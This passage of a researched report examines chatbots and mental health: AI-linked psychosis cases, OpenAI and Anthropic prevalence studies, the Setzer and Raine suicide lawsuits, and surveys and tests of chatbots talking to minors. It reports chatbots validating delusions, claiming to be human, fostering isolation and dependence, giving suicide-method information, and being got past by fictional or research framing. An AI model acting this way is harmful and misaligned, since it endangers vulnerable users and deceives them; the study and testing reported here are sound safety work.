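People may therefore be particularly vulnerable early in psychosis. The difference could also arise because doctors investigate a first episode more thoroughly and ask more about the preceding weeks. Most of these patients had received psychiatric care before. At least five of those in a first psychotic episode had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, presumably for something else.

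Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in six. They classified only three patients as previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had brought on new symptoms. Most of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use was growing quickly anyway.

The 28 patients are 0.013 per cent of everyone in the search. Bergson and colleagues write that this converges with OpenAI's published figures, but the similarity means little because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and of messages.

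### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The last column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
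|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(The share of messages for suicide is broader than the share of users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.)

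OpenAI produced these estimates by writing detailed definitions of each problem, having outside clinicians review them, and running a detection system over real conversations. Its definition of emotional reliance covers attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

When a condition is rare, even small error rates in such a system can greatly distort the estimate of how common it is. Suppose that 300 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system finds all 300 but also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others, it adds about 400 false alarms. It then flags about 700 in a million, or 0.07 per cent, more than twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The system also misses some people, which lowers the estimate, and the company has not published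 the error rates needed to correct for either problem.

The estimates are based on what users express and don't show what ChatGPT contributed. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan may have had it for weeks and had nobody else to tell. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially. Bergson and colleagues still cited them a year later.

In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the chatbot did, using an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone. With the café owner, for example, Claude could distort her beliefs by confirming that she has found a law of nature. It could replace her value judgements by declaring her sister "toxic". It could also take over her actions, for example by writing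 a message ending the relationship, which she sends unchanged.

The most common serious problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or under 1,500 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In some conversations, Claude validated stories of persecution or grand spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes choose it.

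The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. Some users, however, did act on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Privacy rules also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a belief that grew over many chats. The rates are per conversation rather than per person, and someone who talks to Claude ten times a week has ten chances of such a conversation.

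In a separate set of conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people sending feedback had changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings could reward conversations of this kind.

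Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) deals with more ordinary conversations. From a million chats in March and April 2026, the company kept one per user and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model classified 9 per cent of these as sycophantic. The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. Relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, because people asked about them much more often. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in the others. The high rate for spirituality is of some concern because many delusional spirals have had religious or cosmic themes, but it would also include milder cases, such as excessive agreement about a horoscope.

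### How many cases chance would produce

Suppose that chatbots have no effect on psychosis. A billion people use them, and some of those people will become psychotic each year anyway. As a round figure, take 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which is in the range that population studies usually find, although rates vary a good deal with age, place and definition. The expected number is:

1,000,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 250,000 new cases a year

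That is about 4,800 chatbot users a week. If 1 per cent of users talk to a chatbot for hours every day, and they are no more prone to psychosis than anyone else, 2,500 of them will develop it each year. Far fewer cases are known from the press, clinics and support groups, so the number of known cases alone cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis.

It can't show that chatbots are harmless either. If hours of daily use doubled the risk, the 2,500 cases would become 5,000, and 2,500 people would become ill who would otherwise have stayed well. The yearly total would rise from 250,000 to 252,500, a 1 per cent change that nobody would notice in national statistics.

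To detect such an excess, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little. Among 10,000 heavy users followed for a year, they would expect 2.5 new cases if chatbots had no effect and five if they doubled the risk, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 100,000, they would expect 25 or 50, a difference that chance is unlikely to produce. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and include their chat logs.

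Even a clear excess could mean that people in the first stages of psychosis talk to chatbots more. Researchers would need to know people's chatbot use before their first symptoms, their sleep, their drug use and whether they had been ill before. The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could provide another test, because most users didn't choose when it happened. If GPT-4o's flattery had been causing psychosis, new cases among heavy ChatGPT users should have fallen after the switch, relative to cases among heavy users of other chatbots. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, which would blur the comparison because those most attached to it could switch back. Such a study would need cooperation from the companies, which hold the usage records, and from health services, which hold the diagnoses.

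### Trigger, amplifier, theme or symptom

A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. One of the clearest possible cases is that of a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this belief and urged him to keep it from people who would not understand. His smartwatch showed about eight hours of sleep a night, so sleep loss is a less likely explanation than it was for Ms A. But he was writing a thesis while close relatives were seriously ill, and a first manic episode is not unusual at his age. His doctors believe that ChatGPT played a causal role, though they cannot know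 what would have happened without it.

A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it makes an existing illness more severe or longer-lasting. This was by far the most common role at Vanderbilt. In Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), a man used a chatbot to make sense of his psychedelic experiences, and it recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. Drugs could explain the onset of his psychosis, while the chatbot helped sustain the delusions.

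The chatbot may instead supply only a new theme for the delusion, as radio and television did for earlier patients. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a narrative review, includes AI among such themes. Some patients have believed that social media platforms were reading their thoughts. The second Vanderbilt group supports this explanation for some cases, because its 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. The explanation is less convincing where the chatbot argued for the delusion, because radio and television did not respond to patients.

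Finally, heavy use may be an early symptom of psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" from online media before his chatbot use rose sharply. After six weeks of treatment with little improvement, he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A physical illness can also make it harder to tell what came first. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old whose case involved a fever, fluctuating confusion and thousands of chatbot messages.

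These explanations predict different things. If chatbots are triggers, more people will become psychotic. If they are amplifiers, the number of patients may stay the same while episodes become worse or recovery slower. If they only give delusions a new theme, neither the number of patients nor the course of their illness should change. If heavy use is a symptom, it should increase only after other signs of illness have appeared. More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Someone in the first days of mania may sleep less, spend the extra hours with a chatbot, and become more certain of a delusion because the chatbot agrees with it. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a researcher named Chancellor similarly says that AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

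### Whether it needs its own diagnosis

*AI Induced Psychosis*, a Psychiatric News podcast from the American Psychiatric Association, discusses a preliminary proposal for a new syndrome of that name. Supporters can cite cases of delusions without hallucinations, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* distinguishes these patients from people with schizophrenia by their experience of interacting with a chatbot. A recognised diagnosis would also make cases easier to count.

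Delusions without hallucinations also occur in existing disorders, and chatbot use is a circumstance rather than a symptom. Pierre and colleagues thought that brief psychotic disorder or mania could explain Ms A.'s illness. The 28 patients at Vanderbilt had seven main diagnoses among them, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A new diagnosis would be useful if it predicted something the existing ones do not, such as a quick recovery once the person stops using the chatbot. The published cases are too few, and too confounded by medication, to establish that.

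Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. Doctors can record chatbot use without defining a new syndrome, much as they record drinking or drug use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* suggests topics to ask patients about, including why they use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily life.

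### Who appears vulnerable

Østergaard considers chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and urges them to be cautious. For people without a diagnosis, Pierre and colleagues list several risk factors, including lack of sleep, recent trauma, a family history of psychosis, and drugs such as cannabis, caffeine and prescribed stimulants. They also name a tendency towards magical thinking, which Ms A. recognised in herself. They regard it as a warning sign when someone spends time with a chatbot instead of with other people, or treats it as a superhuman or godlike intelligence. Ms A. had a good understanding of how language models work, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough protection.

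Using a chatbot can also cause some of these risks. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that having a chatbot available all night could disturb sleep and encourage people to withdraw from others. But the evidence was still limited. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis that the review found, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

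Earlier illness, sleep loss and drug use all raise the risk of psychosis, so doctors would expect to find these factors among the patients even if chatbots had no effect. To learn who is more sensitive to chatbots, researchers would have to compare heavy users with other people who have the same risk factors. In the Claude conversations, signs of vulnerability were accompanied by a greater potential for distorted beliefs and other disempowerment, but this too is a correlation.

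### Reports of benefit

The Danish search that found 38 patients with apparent harm also found 32 who had used chatbots in ways that might help, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Some Claude users said they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford professional help, so their alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no help at all.

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for treatment. In a 2025 randomised trial, depressive symptoms fell more among people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, than among people on a waiting list, according to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*. Therabot users also reported a bond with it similar to the one patients form with a human therapist. The comparison is weak because people on a waiting list receive no treatment. The result also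 doesn't apply to general-purpose chatbots, or to people with psychosis, for whom a strong bond with an agreeable chatbot could contribute to their problems. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far and wants chatbot therapy to pass the same controlled tests as any other treatment.

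## The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and the lawsuits over minors

Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after about ten months of using Character.AI. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025, about five months after he began telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Both boys' parents sued, and both companies have contested liability. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death. Most of the published messages are excerpts that the parents' lawyers selected.

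### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the allegations of Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, before ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss her suit. At that stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the summary is Garcia's account rather than a finding by the court.

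By that account, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children 12 and up. He talked to characters playing a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it. Garcia found the journal in his bedroom and recovered some of the chats by resetting a password, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025).

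Sewell spent more time alone, left the school basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The chatbot's reply was to come as soon as possible. He asked what if he came right then, and the next reply urged him to. He took his own life moments later.

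The last exchange does not mention death. It appears to show a lover asking for a reunion, which a language model continuing a love scene could easily write. It reads very differently if Sewell had already told the character that he was thinking of suicide, as Garcia alleges. In another exchange she quotes, he wrote that his own world was cruel but that he would keep living and try to get back to Daenerys. He also told the character not to hurt itself "either", which suggests it had just asked him not to hurt himself. It then asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. The character may therefore have discouraged suicide while deepening the attachment that Garcia blames for his death. Tech Justice Law, an organisation representing the family, alleges that at other times the chatbot steered him back to the subject of suicide.

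Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never said it was not human and never told Sewell to talk to someone who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she added that her lawyers had read further messages from his last minutes, but that she had not been able to because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

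### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by November. After his death, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, using his chat logs as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about ways to end his life.

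Several of the alleged replies concern Adam's family. ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had seen only what Adam chose to show him. In March, after a suicide attempt, it advised him to get medical help, but a few hours later it discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. When he worried that his parents would feel guilty about his death, it replied that he did not owe them his survival, although it could have eased his guilt without accepting the plan.

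The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. They say OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations and had told the model to assume that users meant well.

OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility in November 2025. According to its court filing, ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. OpenAI says he got around ChatGPT's warnings by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character, and that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also says he consulted other sources, including another AI service, and told ChatGPT that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

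Both accounts could be accurate but incomplete. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still, at another time, advise a boy against telling his mother. A jury would need the full logs to weigh the two accounts, especially what ChatGPT wrote when Adam was in most danger.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its notoriously sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so that update cannot explain his death. If the Raines are right, earlier versions were already capable of the behavior they allege.

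### Flattery and other failures

| Alleged conduct | Case | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Professing love and asking for loyalty | Setzer | Sentience claim and emotional pressure |
| Characters insisting that they are real people | Setzer | False claim to be human |
| Claiming to understand him better than his family did | Raine | Emotional pressure |
| Discouraging him from telling his mother | Raine | Isolation from help |
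| Validating his despair | Raine | Social sycophancy |
| Giving information about methods | Raine | Answering a dangerous request |
| Carrying on after signs of danger | Both | Poor monitoring and crisis response |

Neither family's case depends on a claim of special status like those ChatGPT made to Allan Brooks or Eugene Torres. The Daenerys character called Sewell its king, but as an endearment inside a story. Praise plays a small part in the Raines' allegations too. The clearest sycophancy they allege is that the chatbot validated Adam's despair, affirming a view of his life that it should have questioned.

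Adam had said he wanted his family to stop him, but ChatGPT discouraged him from letting them find out. Agreement with the user cannot explain this, because an agreeable chatbot would have supported his wish. Training for engagement might have favoured replies that kept him confiding in the chatbot, or months of intimate conversation might have led it to continue in the role of sole confidant. The published excerpts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

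A less sycophantic model might have challenged Adam's reasoning, but it would still have needed to refuse dangerous requests, and someone would still have needed to act on flagged messages.

### What the families have to prove

The Raines' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over a failure to warn. Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, describes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Two negligence claims cover the same faults but require a lack of reasonable care. The other three are a claim for unfair business practices; a wrongful death claim, which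 seeks compensation for the family's own loss; and a survival action, which pursues claims that Adam could have brought himself.

Garcia made similar claims, and Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed in May 2025. In Florida, a person is liable for someone else's suicide only if they owed that person a duty, and the defendants argued that they owed Sewell none. Garcia answered that they controlled the app. Conway found no authority for treating control of an app like a hospital's custody of a patient. But she accepted that a company that releases a product with a foreseeable risk it can control has a duty to reduce that risk or protect people from it.

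In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleges that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown that she monitored his use of technology or usually read warnings, but Conway knew of no rule requiring her to show this. The warning banners in the experiment barely changed a sycophantic chatbot's influence on the adults using it. A warning to a parent could work differently, because a parent can take the app away.

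Garcia also sued over deceptive practices, partly because characters insisted they were real people. This claim went ahead too, so a chatbot's statements about its own nature can be grounds for a suit, at least in this court. Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences.

The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed claims against Google to proceed. Google had employed Character.AI's founders and supplied the company with computing services, and Garcia accuses it of contributing the underlying technology. Eric Goldman, a law professor, worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model liable for what other companies build with it.

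### Speech or product

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Courthouse News reports that it cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game *Dungeons and Dragons* to argue that the medium makes no difference.

Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But it also had to show that its characters' messages are protected speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that they are "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas, so Conway wanted to know how the company's characters were similar. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves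 decisions about content to an AI model.

The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Courthouse News reported the judge as saying that large language models "are not speech". *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an Associated Press report, more accurately said that the judge rejected the arguments "at least for now".

Goldman thinks even this was plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only open question is whose speech they are. FIRE, a free-speech group, made a related argument in a brief urging higher courts to step in. They have a point about the wording of the order, but calling the messages speech would not end the case. People can be liable for speech such as fraud and defamation, and the court would still have to decide how much protection a chatbot's messages to a child deserve.

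Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since strict liability does not cover services or ideas. She treated it as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That includes claims about the failure to check ages, the missing reporting tools and the characters' human mannerisms, but would not include a complaint about what the Daenerys character said.

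Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does, and because design is itself a form of expression. Sycophancy shows how hard the distinction is to draw. It looks like a design defect because developers produce it, usually without meaning to, through their choice of data and reward signals, and can reduce it without banning any topic. But people can observe it only by reading what the chatbot writes, and a less sycophantic model would express different views to its users.

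A song also reaches every listener in the same form, while a chatbot writes each message for one person and can tailor it to what that person has just said. This difference supports the families' case. Goldman would reply with an Illinois ruling that rejected claims about addiction to the game platform Roblox. The court held that expression does not lose protection merely for being impactful.

### Misuse and other causes

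OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use by using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This is a weak answer to the claim that the product was badly designed. A company that scans messages for signs of self-harm expects some users to send them, and such safeguards are meant to protect people like a suicidal teenager.

The point about fiction is stronger, because novelists do ask about suicide and a chatbot that refused them all would be less useful. But if the logs are as the Raines describe them, Adam had been writing about his own suicidal thoughts for months, so there was plenty of evidence that he was not only inventing a character.

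Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are the most serious weakness in his parents' case. They make it less likely that ChatGPT started his crisis, but they do not rule out that it made the crisis worse. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only cause. OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for a list of everyone who had supervised Adam in the previous five years, presumably to look for other causes. Similar questions would have arisen about Sewell, who had a diagnosis and had lost his phone five days before he died. Chat logs cannot show what either boy would have done without a chatbot.

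### The cases in late 2026

Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' mental health, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*. Garcia's case was one of them, so it will not produce a verdict on what caused Sewell's death or an appeals court ruling on speech. Lawyers still cite Conway's order, but it does not bind other courts.

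The Raines' case is still pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all twelve concern deaths. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a motion that discusses eight of the suits. Five of those eight are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and two of the eight involve minors, Adam and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The coordination order, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), also lists Brooks's suit, which concerns his belief in a new mathematics.

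In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date or verdict had been reported by early December. The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product is likely to return, because OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes. OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, a US law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. It is unclear whether the law covers text generated by a company's own model. The speech defence has come up again in a federal suit over a mass shooting in Florida, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

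The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. In a press release, their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT began discussing philosophy with him unprompted, and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that death would free him. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months. The lawyers expect the suit to join the coordinated cases.

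If ChatGPT introduced these ideas, sycophancy explains little, because a sycophantic chatbot mostly follows the user's lead. If Mathias raised them and ChatGPT kept agreeing, his case would look more like a delusional spiral, although a bleak philosophy is not in itself a delusion. The full log could show who raised the ideas first. If a court accepts that Mathias had no earlier problems, OpenAI would lose a defence it has used against the Raines.

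Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and Florida had already done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. To win a case about deceptive claims, a state would have to prove that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading, but it usually would not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

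## Surveys, tests and studies of teenagers who use chatbots

The lawsuits concern a small number of teenagers, but nearly two thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 use AI chatbots, most often to look things up, get help with schoolwork or have fun. Estimates of how many turn to chatbots for comfort or company vary widely, largely because researchers have asked different questions.

### Why the surveys disagree

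McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, report that 12 per cent of US teenagers have used chatbots for emotional support or advice. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, asked a similar question and found 13.1 per cent. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 52 per cent regularly used AI companions. The group's announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), led with the 72 per cent who had tried one.

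Both teams have published newer figures in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026).

| Survey | Date | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | February–March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | Ever seeking advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
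| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Using an AI companion at least a few times a month | 52% |
| McClain and colleagues | September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |

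The 52 per cent figure covers much more than emotional support. Robb and Mann described companions as digital friends or characters, and told teenagers that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. Only 12 per cent of the teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, the same share as in the Pew survey. Nine per cent used one as a friend or best friend, and 8 per cent used one for romance or flirting. Robb told Education Week (2025) that use was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the models behind them, such as ChatGPT.

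The 13.1 per cent figure has a different problem. Moore and colleagues cite it as a figure for teenagers, but the sample included adults up to the age of 21, who sought such advice more often. People aged 18 to 21 made up 37 per cent of the weighted sample, and 22.2 per cent of them had done so. If x is the percentage among those aged 12 to 17, then:

0.37 × 22.2 + 0.63 × x = 13.1

This makes x about 8 per cent. The same calculation for November 2025 gives about 16 per cent, so use among minors may have doubled in roughly nine months. The estimate is rough because the earlier survey had only 147 people aged 18 to 21 and the later one added stress to the list of feelings.

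Common Sense Media's 2026 figure is higher still, but it may include children who told a chatbot about something like a row with a friend without looking for support. It also includes children who told a chatbot about such things less than once a month. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56 per cent of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent an AI chatbot. Teenagers aren't unusual in using chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a higher share among young adults than Pew's figure for teenagers.

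These figures don't measure how often chatbots flatter teenagers or tell them they are special. The closest result comes from Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, in which 11 per cent of young AI users agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do. Among those who had discussed their feelings with it, 25 per cent agreed. Some companion chatbots encourage this belief, but a child could also form it without a chatbot's encouragement.

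### Researchers posing as minors

Adult researchers have set up accounts in the names of invented children to see what chatbots write to minors. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI that the group ran with the Heat Initiative, another advocacy group. The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15. Emma, for example, was a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression, and Amir was a 14-year-old who had just moved to a new state and was struggling to make friends.

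For each child, the researchers picked ten popular characters likely to appeal to that child. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. They dropped characters that gave only perfunctory or repetitive replies and held longer conversations with the other 26. Over about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes.

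| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

ParentsTogether Action does not give the total number of replies, so the share that was harmful is unknown. If the characters replied every 30 seconds, they sent about 6,000 replies, of which 11 per cent were harmful. If they replied once a minute, the share would be 22 per cent. The groups published the transcripts, so other researchers could work out the true figure.

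They also did not count declarations of love, claims to be real and requests for secrecy separately, though all three occurred. Mashable reports that a character playing a celebrity told a supposed minor that nothing would stop it "from loving you or wanting to be with you". An 18-year-old boyfriend character agreed that its relationship with a 14-year-old was special and suggested hiding it from their parents. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who helped devise the categories, writes that almost every companion claimed to be real. One character, presented as an autism therapist, told Emma it was a real person with years of training, then said its degree was in economics.

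The researchers counted excessive praise and claims of a "special" relationship as signs of grooming. These replies flattered the child or the relationship, but they were much less extreme than telling a child that they have a cosmic mission. Some harmful replies were unkind rather than flattering. An Eeyore character told Emma that the only two friends who had come to her birthday party had done so to mock her, which could isolate a real child as effectively as "only I understand you". A pirate-story character told her that she had no ambition and would waste her life. More agreeable characters might not have insulted her, but they would still have been unsafe.

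Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports similar behaviour in tests of other companions, which often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. When testers said their friends were worried about their use of the app, companions discouraged them from listening. Companions also supported plans to drop out of school. Common Sense Media gives examples of these responses but no counts. The products included Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, according to *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*, an article from CSBA, a school boards' association.

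General assistants have had problems too. Altiorem's *Fake friend* summarises a 2025 test in which researchers registered with ChatGPT as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. More than half of the prompts produced unsafe answers. Education Week reports that ChatGPT recommended crisis lines, but the researchers could get around its safeguards by saying the information was for a presentation. OpenAI replied that it was working on better ways to detect distress. ChatGPT's failure here was mainly in not refusing dangerous requests, which can happen without flattery.

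A test in November 2025 was more relevant to delusional spirals. Researchers used teenage accounts where they could and turned on parental controls. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the chatbots did fairly well in very short exchanges where a user openly described a mental health problem, but much worse in long conversations. A test that scores a single answer would miss this decline. In Education Week's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, the researcher Nina Vasan says that chatbots sometimes validated psychotic delusions, and mentions a tester who claimed to have invented something.

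### What staged conversations leave unknown

The testers partly shaped the conversations. When Amir suggested smuggling his phone into school so he could talk to a superhero character at lunch, the character praised the idea and explained how to hide the phone. A real boy might never have suggested it. In other conversations, the character itself raised the dangerous subject, which is stronger evidence against the app. A homework character refused to buy Amir alcohol, but had already agreed to pose as a school friend so his parents would not be suspicious.

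The researchers dropped the dullest characters, which may have made the average conversation look more harmful than it is. But every character they picked had already had at least 5,000 interactions, so the researchers had not sought out obscure ones. Character.AI said that users had created the two celebrity characters that drew press attention, and that it had removed them. The fact that users created them may help explain the replies, but a child would still have read the same replies.

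Surveys of real children suggest that many do not notice anything wrong. Of the companion users that Robb and Mann surveyed, 66 per cent had never felt uncomfortable with anything a companion said or did, and 6 per cent had frequently felt uncomfortable. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17 per cent of young chatbot users had seen something they thought was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult the last time it happened. These questions detect flattery poorly, though, because a child who enjoys praise has no reason to report it.

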